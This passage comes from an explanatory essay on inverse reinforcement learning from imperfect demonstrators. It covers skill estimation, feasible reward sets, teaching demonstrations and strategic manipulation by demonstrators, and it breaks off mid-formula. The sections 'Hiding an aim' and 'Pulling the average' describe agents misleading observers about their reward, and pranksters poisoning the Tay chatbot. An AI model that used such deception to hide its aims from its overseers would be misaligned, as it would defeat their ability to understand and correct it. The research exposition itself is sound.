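| Approach | What the collector needs besides the trajectories |
|---|---|
| Estimate each person's skill | A record of who did what, and a model of how weaker people differ from better ones |
| Rank the trajectories | An order of quality, or a reliable way to produce worse trajectories |
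| Intersect sets of feasible rewards | An upper limit on how much reward each person loses |
| Filter the data | Some examples known to be good, or a rule for recognising poor ones |

### Estimating skill

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate each person's skill from records of who took which action. They assume that every action comes from either one best policy or one weaker policy, and that people differ only in how often they use each. If 90 per cent of one driver's actions are good and 10 per cent of another's are, then an action typical of the first driver is probably good. The method trains a classifier to predict who took each action and converts its predictions into a probability that the action is good. It then re-estimates everyone's skill and repeats the process.

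The labels "good" and "poor" could be swapped throughout and still explain the data equally well, much as Armstrong and Mindermann could reverse the sign of a reward without changing the behaviour. Pan and colleagues resolve this ambiguity by asking an expert to check five labels, and find that checking one works about as well. They also assume that skill varies, and restart the calculation whenever the estimates are nearly equal.

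In tests on six simulated demonstrators controlling simulated robots, the method estimated the share of good actions with an average error below half a percentage point when the true share ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. When the true share ranged only from 5 to 15 per cent, the method overestimated it, giving figures of 18 to 29 per cent for a two-legged robot. Further training, in which the robot practised the task, corrected most of the wrong labels. But that stage requires a rough figure for the share of actions to treat as good. With a four-legged robot, the final score was 5,932 when this figure matched the true 10 per cent, and 1,757 when it was 20 per cent. Setting it too low, at 5 per cent, did almost no harm.

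Pan and colleagues built their demonstrators by mixing two policies, exactly as the method assumes, but real people make different kinds of mistakes. The method also learns a score for imitating good actions, which may not be the reward function the demonstrators had in mind.

Beliaev and Pedarsani estimate skill within IRL itself. They give each person a bias u, which distorts the shared reward weights w, and a precision κ, which measures how consistently the person acts on the distorted weights. When actions have predictable results, the model is

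P(trajectory) = exp(κ(w + u) · f) / Z

People with higher precision have more influence on w. However, adding any amount to w and subtracting the same amount from everyone's u leaves every prediction unchanged. If all the commuters in a city overestimate the noise on the main road, the model fits their choices equally well whether we attribute them to that shared mistake or to a real dislike of noise. Setting w to zero and attributing everything to individual biases would fit just as well. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising large biases, but they offer no guarantee of recovering the true reward.

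In their grid-world tests, the method improved on maximum entropy IRL by 30.3 per cent on average. They drew the biases at random around zero, so the biases tended to cancel out across people. They also combined recordings of a trained program and of human players playing two Atari games. Adding the human data raised their method's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert. A comparable method without skill estimates gained almost nothing from the human data.

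### Ranking trajectories

A collector who can't say how good each trajectory is may still be able to say which of two is better. T-REX, a method from 2019, learns a reward from such rankings. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes T-REX as applying the usual comparison formula to the total reward of each trajectory. The learned reward can rate a new trajectory above the best demonstration. For example, if someone ranks a 25-minute trip above a 30-minute one, and the 30-minute trip above a 35-minute one, a reward for speed explains the order and would rank a 20-minute trip higher still.

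D-REX, which followed in 2020, produces its own rankings. It trains a policy to copy the demonstrators, adds random noise to that policy, and ranks the noisier trajectories lower. This replaces the human ranking with the assumption that more noise makes a trajectory worse.

Kim and colleagues object that people with different specialities may be impossible to rank by quality. They also show that a ranking can mislead even when every comparison in it is correct. Suppose only one of three actions has any value. One demonstrator always takes it. Two mediocre demonstrators take it one time in 100 and otherwise both take the same worthless action, while a fourth always takes the other worthless action. The collector has only three comparisons, which correctly rank each of the first three demonstrators above the fourth. T-REX then assigns all the reward to the worthless action that the mediocre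 pair favour, because it appears on the winning side of two of the three comparisons. Adding the comparisons between the perfect demonstrator and the mediocre pair would correct the result, so the failure depends on which comparisons the collector has.

### Sets of feasible rewards

The methods so far each pick one reward function. An alternative is to keep the set of all reward functions consistent with what the collector knows (the *feasible reward set*) and shrink it as more people contribute.

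*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a group with one optimal demonstrator and several weaker ones. Its example is a racing team with professionals, test drivers and trainees. Suppose a test driver brakes earlier than the professional, and the team knows that the test driver performs at most slightly worse. This rules out every reward function that makes braking early far worse than braking late. A weaker driver adds no information if they behave exactly like the professional, or if the known limit on how much worse they perform is very loose.

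Kim and colleagues removed the need for an optimal demonstrator. For each person, the collector declares a *suboptimality level*, an upper limit on how much reward that person loses compared with the best possible behaviour. A candidate reward function stays in the set only if, for every person,

reward of the best behaviour − reward of the person's behaviour ≤ declared level

with both terms calculated under the candidate. In longer tasks, these are averages per step that give later steps less weight. The rewards of all state-action pairs must be non-negative and add up to 1, because otherwise halving every reward would halve every loss. These conditions are linear, so standard software can search the set. They also require no formula for how people make mistakes, which avoids the misspecification problems of the previous section but makes everything depend on the declared levels.

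### A worked example

Suppose there is one state with three actions, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A demonstrator, Ines, picks A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. She earns 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51, while always picking A would earn 0.6, so she loses 0.09. The same calculation under other candidates gives:

| Candidate reward for A, B, C | Best action earns | Ines earns | Ines loses |
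|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 (true) | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

If Ines declares a level of 0.09, the set includes the true reward and excludes the false candidate that makes C the best action. If she is modest and declares 0.15, the set also includes the false candidate. If she boasts and declares 0.05, the set excludes the true reward.

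Even when the level is declared honestly, the set contains false candidates, including one that makes B the best action and one that makes all actions equal. Kim and colleagues choose the reward function in the set that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline policy known to be bad, such as picking actions at random. At a declared level of 0.09, this gives (0.65, 0.35, 0), which puts the actions in the right order. At 0.15 it gives (0.75, 0.25, 0), which exaggerates the advantage of A. If Ines claims to be perfect by declaring 0, it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), so her mistakes are counted as a preference for B.

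The method thus depends on people stating their skill honestly, and the calculation will not show when they don't. A reward that is equal everywhere gives every person a loss of zero, so it satisfies any set of declared skill levels. Some reward therefore always fits the declarations, however much people overstate their skill. A collector who pays more for skill gives people a reason to overstate it.

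### Why the set shrinks

Each new person only adds a condition, so the set of reward functions can never grow. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks exactly when the new person's declared level is below the largest loss that any reward function still in the set would assign to them.

Suppose Omar picks A 70 per cent of the time and C 30 per cent. His true loss is 0.15, and he declares it honestly. Under the false candidate (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), he would lose 0.19, which is more than he declared. His data therefore rule out a candidate that Ines's data allowed, even though he is a worse demonstrator.

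Passing a simpler test guarantees that the set shrinks, without a search of the whole set. The collector computes a threshold by dividing the share of time the new person spends on previously unvisited state-action pairs by the number of pairs already visited. If the person's declared level is below this threshold, the set shrinks, because the old set always contains a reward that treats all the already visited pairs as equally good and the rest as worthless, and the new person would lose exactly the threshold amount under it. For Omar, the threshold is 0.3/2 = 0.15. His level equals it, so he just fails this test, although he passes the exact one.

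### Two recovery guarantees

Shrinking the set of reward functions is useful only if those that remain get closer to the true one. Kim and colleagues measure the remaining gap as the largest loss that any reward function still in the set assigns to the truly best behaviour. They prove two upper limits on this gap, and both assume that no declared level is so low that it excludes the true reward function.

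When the demonstrators, or some blend of them, come close to the best behaviour, the gap is at most the distance between the blend and the best behaviour, plus the blend's declared level. The distance is the sum of the differences in how often each action occurs. For Ines, the distance is 0.3 + 0.3 and the declared level is 0.09, so the limit is 0.69. The actual gap is about 0.13, so the limit can be very loose. Omar's data remove some false candidates but leave this worst case unchanged.

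The other guarantee allows every demonstrator to be poor, provided that between them they expose every badly wrong reward. Its proof splits a person's loss under a false reward into three parts, with the help of a reference reward under which the truly best behaviour is optimal:

- the loss of the truly best behaviour under the false reward
- the increase in the best behaviour's lead over the person when the false reward replaces the reference
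- the person's loss under the reference reward

For Omar, with the false candidate (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and the reference (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), the parts are 0.100, 0.015 and 0.075. Their sum, 0.19, exceeds his declared level of 0.15. In general, let δ be the largest gap the collector will accept. A false reward that gives the best behaviour a loss of more than δ is ruled out if some person's lead term is positive and that person's loss under the reference is within δ of the declared level. If every such reward is ruled out, the gap is at most δ.

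Kim and colleagues also show that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough. But a collector can't check the condition in advance, because it refers to the best behaviour, which nobody has demonstrated. Vague declarations also make the condition harder to meet, because a declared level far above any plausible loss for that person excludes very little.

### Where maximum entropy stays wrong

Suppose one demonstrator takes the right one of two actions 99 times in 100 and declares a level of 0.01, while nine others always take the wrong action and declare a level of 1. Since no loss can exceed 1, the nine add no constraint. The good demonstrator's condition allows the wrong action to be better by at most about 0.01. The right action makes up only about 10 per cent of the data, so a maximum entropy learner that treats all ten people as equally precise gives all the reward to the wrong one.

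Kim and colleagues prove that lowering the precision of the self-declared bad demonstrators does not solve this if the precisions are fixed in advance, because enough bad demonstrators will still outweigh the good one. The proof doesn't cover methods that estimate precision from the data, such as Beliaev and Pedarsani's. The comparison also favours the feasible set because that approach can use the good demonstrator's declaration as a hard limit, while the maximum entropy learner can use it only to set a weight.

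### Tests with simulated demonstrators

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each of which moves a traveller to another square. Their simulated demonstrators knew only some of the portals and ignored the rest. In one test, each demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each knew one portal that none of the others knew. Every demonstrator supplied 100 trajectories. The table gives the loss of the truly optimal behaviour under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

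| Test | Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing knowledge | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The result for one portal each is more striking because no demonstrator came close to the best behaviour, yet the feasible set nearly recovered a reward that supports that behaviour. Maximum entropy IRL hardly improved.

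They ran a similar test with a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which solved arithmetic problems by writing a chain of calls to five tools, such as add and multiply. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one tool and wrote "unknown" wherever another was needed. The researchers then checked how often the trained model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. With the feasible-set method, this share rose from 63.7 per cent with one demonstrator to 75.2 per cent with five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than chance.

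Part of that advantage may come from the feasible-set method also receiving answers in which every tool was "unknown", as examples of what to avoid, which the maximum entropy method did not receive. More importantly, Kim and colleagues used a declared level of 0.1 for everyone throughout, so the experiments show that a rough common figure can work but don't test what happens when individuals misstate their skill. When the levels are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a generous figure and lowering it while monitoring performance on held-out data. That requires an independent measure of good performance, which a collector who turns to IRL may not have.

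### Filtering the data

Instead of modelling poor demonstrations, a collector can discard them. Two studies from 2026 do this for robots that people operate by remote control.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, score a trajectory by its influence on the trained policy. They first train a policy on all the data. For each recorded step, they then calculate the gradient, the direction in which that step would push the policy's parameters, and compare it with the gradients from a small set of demonstrations known to be good, usually ten. The step's score is its similarity to the closest match. They average these scores over each trajectory and keep the highest-scoring trajectories.

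In a simulated task of putting a drink can in a bin, half of the 200 training trajectories were failures. A policy trained on the filtered data succeeded 99.2 per cent of the time, against 76.0 per cent with the best competing filter. When a real robot had to pick up a banana, the success rates were 86.7 and 56.7 per cent. In both cases, Lee and colleagues kept as many trajectories as there were successes in the data, a number that a data collector might not know.

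*An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) describes a filter that needs no good examples. Inexperienced operators tend to overshoot, correct and hesitate, which adds rapid variations to the path of the robot's hand. The researchers split each path into slow and fast oscillations with a Fourier transform, add up their power, and discard the trajectories with the highest totals. Ranking a data set takes about ten seconds, compared with five or six hours for two competing methods.

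Across eight benchmark conditions, discarding half the data raised the average success rate from 58 to 74 per cent. The researchers also asked five older adults at a retirement facility to each teach a robot to open a microwave. Discarding 40 per cent of each person's demonstrations raised the average success rate from 15 to 38 per cent, and all five robots improved.

It is less clear that the score measures smoothness. By Parseval's theorem, the total power over all frequencies depends only on the squared positions along the path, not on their order. Shuffling the positions would make the motion erratic without changing the total. Under some scalings of the power, the total also grows with the length of the recording. With the formula as Sojib and colleagues write it, the filter may therefore work partly because clumsy demonstrations take longer.

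Both studies tested their filters on policies that copy actions, not on reward inference. Such a policy usually does better without poor examples, but IRL also learns from how often people choose the worse option, as the commuter did on 20 mornings by taking the slower canal road. If a filter removed half of those mornings as poor driving, the odds of taking the faster road would rise from 4 to 8, and the inferred penalty per minute would rise by half, from 0.277 to 0.416. Quiet would then seem to be worth 3.3 minutes instead of 5.

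### Unusual but sincere trajectories

A filter can also remove people whose aims or methods differ from the majority's. The influence filter measures how useful a trajectory is for reproducing the chosen examples, not its quality. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues took 80 trajectories of people moving a peach, a mango and other objects, and used the filter to pick the half that would most help a robot learn to move a banana. The discarded half had nothing wrong with it. They also report that scoring single steps instead of whole trajectories tended to discard some successful strategies. Whoever picks the ten good examples therefore has a lot of influence over which ways of doing the task are kept.

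The filter of Sojib and colleagues would penalize demonstrations from someone with a tremor, or from someone who moves slowly because they are carrying a full cup. They acknowledge that it can accept a smooth demonstration that fails at the task. They designed it to catch inadvertent errors, not deliberate attempts to fool the learner, which can also be smooth.

Watching the same person again helps only partly, because people repeat their bad habits as well as the detours they have a reason for.

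The risk is greater when the learner treats unusual actions as evidence of what to avoid. Bu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human Intent from Imperfect Demonstrations with Confidence-based Inverse soft-Q Learning*, score each step of a robot's motion by whether it heads roughly straight for the target, and treat the rest as noise. They compared ignoring the noisy steps with penalising them in the learned reward, and found that penalising matched human intent better. Penalising is reasonable if the steps really are noise. But if a person steers the robot arm around a glass that isn't in the learner's model, the penalty trains the robot not to go around it.

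## Why would someone supply a misleading trajectory?

The demonstrators so far have made mistakes, but they were trying to do the task in front of them. People may also choose a trajectory for the money it brings, or for its effect on the machine that learns from it. Writing a demonstrator's interest as a sum keeps these motives apart:

interest = payment − effort + β × direct consequences + value of what the machine later does

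Direct consequences are the effects of the demonstration itself on the person, such as a late arrival or a noisy drive. Their weight, β, is the *personal stake*. It is high for someone driving to work and close to zero for someone driving the same roads in a simulator. Effort is the attention and care the person puts in.

IRL normally assumes that people act only on the direct consequences. If any of the other three terms changes a trajectory, the learner mistakes the change for a preference.

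### Pay and effort

The commuter in the earlier examples puts a weight of 0.277 on a minute and 1.386 on a unit of noise, so avoiding one unit of noise is worth five minutes. Suppose a collector pays for recordings of the drive. A flat fee per trip doesn't affect the choice of route, because it adds the same amount to both routes and cancels out of the formula. A fee per recorded minute favours the slower route. If that fee is worth 0.1 units a minute to the commuter, the net weight on a minute falls to 0.177, and the share of mornings on the main road falls from 80 to 71 per cent. The evening trips don't change, because both routes then take equally long. The learner therefore estimates that avoiding one unit of noise is worth 1.386/0.177, or 7.8 minutes.

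Effort matters most when the demonstrator has little at stake. In the evenings, an attentive commuter takes the quiet canal road 80 times in 100, and one who picks at random takes it 50 times. Attention saves an average of 0.3 units of noise per evening, worth 0.3 × 1.386, or 0.416. If attention takes 0.1 units of effort, it is worthwhile on a real drive. In a simulator there is no noise to avoid, so a commuter who earns a flat fee and doesn't care what the machine learns does best by picking at random. The learner then infers that quiet is worth nothing.

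The collector can't simply pay for attention, because the recording shows which road the commuter took but not how carefully they chose it. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, pays an agent to do something but sees only part of what the agent does. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) analyses a version in which the principal wants creative effort but can pay only for a measure of performance that mechanical effort also raises. Generative AI makes the problem worse by making mechanical effort easier. A collector who pays per completed demonstration has a similar problem. A robot operator who carelessly puts the cup on the shelf earns as much as a careful one, and someone hired to write worked solutions could have a language model write them.

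### Teaching instead of doing

A demonstrator who wants the machine to do well can also depart from ordinary behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes learning as a game between a person and a robot. Their interests do not conflict because both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function.

In their example, the person and the robot make office supplies. The person's preference is a number θ between 0 and 1, and the reward is

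θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples

The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot starts out considering every θ equally likely. It watches the person, estimates θ and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If it sees two staples, it makes 90 staples, and if it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, a very slight preference for staples.

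| The person makes | Reward from the person's items | The robot makes | Reward from the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

Making two staples is worth 0.02 more in itself than making one of each, but one of each is the better demonstration because it stops the robot from overreacting to the person's slight preference. Making one of each leads to a total of 51 whatever θ is, while two paperclips lead to 92θ and two staples to 92(1 − θ). One of each is therefore best whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

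Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested teaching on a grid where a simulated person steered a robot for the first half of the time. The robot inferred a reward function with maximum entropy IRL and acted alone for the second half. One kind of demonstrator simply collected as much reward as possible. The other chose the trajectory with the highest value of

reward of the trajectory − η × (gap in feature counts)²

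The gap is the distance between the feature counts of this one trajectory and the average counts the robot would expect from someone with the true reward function. The number η sets how much the demonstrator cares about closing this gap. This suits a learner that matches average feature counts.

In one case, the reward-collecting demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. The teaching demonstrator visited both good areas. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after teaching demonstrations, whether the reward had three features or ten. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate amount of noise in the person's choices. If the robot assumes the choices are random, it learns nothing from them, and if it assumes they are perfect, it can't distinguish between the many reward functions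 that share a best path.

Real people also teach in this way. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues recruited 60 people online to play a game on a grid of coloured tiles. White tiles were safe, a yellow tile ended the round with a prize, and each of three other colours was either safe or cost two points. All the players knew which colours were safe. One group just played for points. The other did too, but knew that another person would watch them, then play on a different grid and add to their bonus.

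The first group took efficient routes, while the second wandered over several safe colours and looped across the borders between them. On average, players in the second group revisited squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the first. A detour over orange tiles is good evidence that orange is safe, since someone who lost points there would avoid it. Although the second group was teaching, it won about as many points as the first. A standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that nobody is teaching, learned the value of the colours better from the second group.

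That result may depend on Ho and colleagues' decision to cap the algorithm's value for each coloured tile at zero. Without this cap, the loops could have looked like a preference for orange tiles.

### When the learner expects a teacher

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that even if people teach, building a learner that expects teaching is riskier than building one that doesn't. In their example, a robot knows that it may use the pavement and needs to learn whether it may cross the grass. When crossing is allowed, a person who isn't trying to teach uses grass and pavement equally often, while a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed.

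Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees someone on the pavement. If it takes the behaviour literally, it lowers the probability to one third. If it assumes the person is teaching, it lowers the probability to zero, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. When the person wasn't teaching, a robot that assumed they were may have ruled out the truth. The opposite mistake is milder, because a robot that takes a teacher's behaviour literally is only less certain than it could be.

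Milli and Dragan prove that the order is the same in any game where both sides share the payoff:

| Rank | The person | The learner assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teaches | Teaching |
| 2 | Teaches | No teaching |
| 3 | Doesn't teach | No teaching |
| 4 | Doesn't teach | Teaching |

The first pair does at least as well as the second, and the third at least as well as the fourth, because a learner does best with the right model of the person. The second does at least as well as the third because teaching, by definition, improves the result for a learner that takes behaviour literally. So when both kinds of learner have the wrong model of the person, the one that takes behaviour literally does at least as well as the one that expects teaching.

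They checked the ranking on the tile-game recordings. The learner that wrongly expected teaching did significantly worse than the one that wrongly took behaviour literally. The literal learner was slightly more accurate even with the players who had a reason to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant.

One reason may be that people differ. The teaching model described only 70 per cent of those players better than the literal model did. In simulations, that mixture of players reduced the accuracy of the learner that used the teaching model to 90 per cent and hardly affected the literal learner. But at 90 per cent it would still have been more accurate than the literal learner, so the players must have departed from the model in other ways too. A model that allowed for the mixture predicted the players' moves much better, but using it did not improve the learner's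 estimates of the reward.

### Hiding an aim

Some demonstrators are worse off if an observer learns what they want. Forest rangers, for instance, patrol where the animals are, so poachers can find the animals by watching the patrols. Research on hiding a reward function mostly uses software agents, so it measures what an agent gives up by hiding its reward function but not how often human demonstrators try to hide theirs.

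*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) studies a radar whose adversary sends it interference and watches how it responds. In each round, the radar picks the signal that gives the clearest picture within its power budget. The adversary already knows what counts as a clear picture and wants to infer the budget, so the radar has a constraint to hide rather than a reward function.

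The adversary looks for budgets that could explain all the radar's responses together, and is more confident in a budget that fits them by a wide margin. The radar therefore departs from its true budget by a slightly different amount in each round, so that its responses fit that budget only narrowly. Pattanayak and colleagues calculate the smallest departures that shrink the margin by a chosen proportion. In a simulation of 100 rounds, shrinking the margin further required larger departures, but small ones already made the adversary's estimate much worse.

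The simplest way to try to hide a preference is to act more randomly. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) proves that this fails against maximum entropy IRL if the agent randomises as much as it can while keeping its reward above a chosen floor. The resulting behaviour is exactly what the maximum entropy model predicts for someone with the same reward function scaled down. The commuter's two inferred weights would shrink by the same factor, as they do with equal carelessness morning and evening, so quiet would still seem to be worth five minutes.

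Chirra and colleagues instead have the agent mislead the observer. They construct an *anti-reward*, which is high for behaviour that the agent's true reward function would discourage. The agent collects as much anti-reward as it can while keeping its true reward above the floor. A commuter could do something similar by taking the canal road on only 60 evenings in 100. The inferred weight on noise would fall to ln(60/40), or 0.405, and quiet would seem worth 1.5 minutes. By the commuter's real weights, 20 extra noisy evenings are as bad as 100 minutes of driving, an average of one minute per evening over the 100 evenings.

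The table compares the two methods by the correlation between the true reward and the reward an observer inferred. A lower correlation means the method hid the true reward better. The observer knew exactly how often the agent took each action in each state.

| Environment | Acting randomly | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly generated | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Frozen lake, small | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Frozen lake, large | 0.56 | 0.14 |
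| Four rooms, small | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Four rooms, large | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Computer network defence | 0.09 | 0.22 |

Chirra and colleagues write that misleading the observer hid the reward best in every environment, but random behaviour hid it better in the network task. They also tested two observers that expected deception. Both sorted the agent's behaviour into clusters, then one learned only from the largest cluster and the other only from a cluster picked at random. Both did worse than ordinary IRL.

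Hiding can be much less efficient when the observer watches a single trip. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, simulated agents travelling to one of several possible destinations. One agent chose moves that made sense for several destinations. Another sometimes made moves that suited none of them, and in some cases its path was more than four times as long as the honest one. The first agent took shorter paths but hid its destination less well.

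### Holding back to protect future work

Workers paid by output have long had a reason to conceal how fast they can work. Suppose a packer can fill 100 boxes a day at $1 each, and the firm cuts the next day's rate to 75 cents for anyone who fills more than 80. Filling 100 boxes on both days earns $175. Filling only 80 on the first day and 100 on the second earns $180 for less effort. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and it arises because the employer can't credibly promise to ignore what good performance reveals.

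*Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) had people do a real task over two periods in a laboratory at Texas Tech University. Participants held back in the first period when high individual output would lower their own pay rate in the second. They hardly held back when the cut depended on the whole group's output, since each person could work at full speed and leave it to others to hold back. When group members could talk beforehand, they held back again. Holding back also made people less productive later, probably because they had practised less.

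In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in the laboratory, but these nearly disappeared when they introduced competition in the labour market.

Evidence from a real workplace is less clear. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2023) reports an experiment with 1,294 new warehouse workers, some of whom the firm had randomly assigned to a scheme that based each worker's target partly on their own past speed. Workers on this scheme put in 0.1 per cent less effort than the others, which was not a statistically significant difference. A model of fully rational workers predicted a drop of at least 5.5 per cent.

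The workers did respond to incentives, since their effort had risen 12.5 per cent when the firm added fixed-target bonuses to hourly pay. Abeler and colleagues attribute the lack of a ratchet effect to the scheme's complexity. In an online version of the task, only 19 per cent of workers mentioned the effect on future targets when they described the best strategy, compared with 44 per cent under a simpler scheme.

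People may hold back in the same way when a recording will train a machine to replace them, but this is a conjecture. The incentive is similar, because showing full skill now can reduce what the employer will pay for it later. The warehouse result may not carry over, though, because this incentive may be easier to understand than a formula for targets, and the worker could lose a whole job.

But pooling recordings from many people weakens the incentive. A packer who slows down alone loses pay and barely changes what the machine learns, much like a member of one of Cardella and Depew's groups. Their results suggest that workers are more likely to slow down if they can talk to each other and agree to do it. If a whole workforce did slow down, a learner that matches average feature counts would copy the slow pace and might infer that packers care little about speed.

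### Three explanations for one record

Suppose a commuter takes the canal road on 94 of 100 evenings. The odds are about 16, so the learner infers a weight on noise of about 2.77 and concludes that quiet is worth ten minutes. The true value could still be five, for any of these reasons:

- *Sincere error*: the commuter believes that the canal road is quieter by two units, when the difference is one.
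- *Helpful exaggeration*: the commuter worries that the learner will overlook the preference for quiet, and makes it obvious.
- *Self-interested distortion*: the commuter lives on the main road and hopes that driverless cars trained on the recordings will use the canal road.

The inferred weight is twice the true one in all three cases, so good intentions do not improve the estimate. Inspecting the recordings is also unlikely to tell the cases apart. Liu and colleagues showed partial paths to 69 people and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. After a quarter of the path, the participants' guesses were close to chance, and they tended to favour a wrong destination even when the agent was honest.

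A collector would learn more by changing the circumstances. The table shows on how many evenings out of 100 each commuter should take the canal road if the explanation is right.

| Explanation | On trips before the study | After hearing that the learner takes choices literally | After seeing noise measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere error | 94 | 94 | 80 |
| Helpful exaggeration | 80 | 80 | 94 |
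| Self-interested distortion | 80 | 94 | 94 |

The first comparison requires records of ordinary trips, such as a phone's location history, which the commuter may not want to share. The second works only on people who don't recognize its purpose, because a self-interested commuter who recognizes it can drop back to 80 until the test ends.

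## How far can one demonstrator steer the result, and can a learning rule stop it?

A machine trained on pooled recordings from a whole town has to serve people who want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models this situation, and Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) extended the model later that year in a second paper with the same main title. Each of N people has a private reward function and supplies one trajectory. The machine infers a reward function from the pooled trajectories and then acts on everyone's behalf. Its designers want it to maximise the sum of the people's rewards, while each person wants it to maximise their own.

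In the paperclip game, the person and the robot shared one reward function, so the person had no reason to mislead the robot. When several people give demonstrations, one of them can gain by giving a false one. Suppose they demonstrate in a simulator, so they have no personal stake in the demonstration itself (β = 0) and care only about what the machine does later.

### Pulling the average

A town trains a self-driving taxi on demonstrations from two residents, Lena and Tariq. Driving style runs from 0 (very cautious) to 1 (very brisk). Lena's ideal is 0.2 and Tariq's is 0.6, and each wants the taxi to drive as close to their ideal as possible. The learner matches the average of the demonstrations, so if both honestly demonstrate their ideals, the taxi's style is 0.4.

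Let d be one person's demonstration and S the sum of everyone else's. The taxi's style is then (d + S)/N. Setting this equal to the person's ideal t and solving for d gives the best false demonstration:

d = N × t − S

For Tariq this is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0. If he demonstrates 1.0, the average is 0.6, which is what he wants. Fickinger and colleagues derive the same formula for lists of feature counts.

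Sometimes the formula gives a value that is impossible to demonstrate. If a third resident, Joan, demonstrates her ideal of 0.4, Tariq would need to demonstrate 3 × 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.2. The most he can demonstrate is 1.0, which moves the average from 0.4 to 0.53.

Each demonstrator has less influence on the result when more people take part. Among 1,000 residents, Tariq's exaggeration moves the taxi by only 0.0004. But this protection depends on limits to how extreme a demonstration can be and how many one person can supply. If Tariq supplies three trajectories for each one of Lena's, he needs to demonstrate only 0.73 to get his 0.6. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released on Twitter in 2016 that learned from its conversations. Within a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages.

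Lena can exaggerate too. When Tariq demonstrates 1.0, her formula gives 2 × 0.2 − 1.0, which is below zero, so her best reply is 0. Tariq's best reply to 0 is still 1.0. The taxi ends up at 0.5, and neither can get a result they like better by changing only their own demonstration. Any two residents with ideals on opposite sides of 0.5 would produce the same pair of recordings, so the collector learns who wants the brisker taxi but not how brisk either of them wants it.

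### Computing a false trajectory

On a map or a grid, the demonstrator has to find a trajectory whose feature counts come close to the target. Checking every possible trajectory is impractical. With four possible moves at each of 40 steps, there are 4^40 sequences of moves, more than 10^24.

Fickinger and colleagues search over *occupancy measures* instead. An occupancy measure gives the probability that the demonstrator is in a given state and takes a given action at each time step. With 30 squares, 40 steps and four moves, it consists of only 4,800 numbers. They must satisfy linear equations, because the probability of being on a square at one step must equal the probability of having moved there from the step before. The average feature counts are a weighted sum of these numbers, so minimising the squared distance between the counts and the target is a least-squares problem with linear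 constraints. Standard methods solve it in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

Demonstrators can manipulate feature matching with a quick calculation, whereas voting researchers have hoped that for some voting rules the calculation would take too long to be practical. A lack of information is a bigger obstacle, since the formula requires the other demonstrators' feature counts. But demonstrators who know which side of the average they are on also know in which direction to exaggerate.

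The first of the two papers tested the calculation on a 5-by-6 grid with three features and 40 steps. The strategic demonstrator weighted the features 0.9, 1 and 0. When the other person cared only about the third feature, the solver found a dishonest trajectory that scored higher than the honest one. When the other person cared only about the first feature, which the strategic demonstrator also valued, the honest trajectory was best. The score included the reward the demonstrator collected while demonstrating, which favours honesty.

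Fickinger and colleagues call this solver heuristic, because the distance to a target only approximates what the demonstrator wants. The approximation can be misleading. Suppose a person's reward is a weighted sum of features, w · f, and the machine reproduces the average feature counts by choosing at random in the right proportions. The person's reward from the machine is then

(w · own feature counts + w · sum of the others' feature counts) / N

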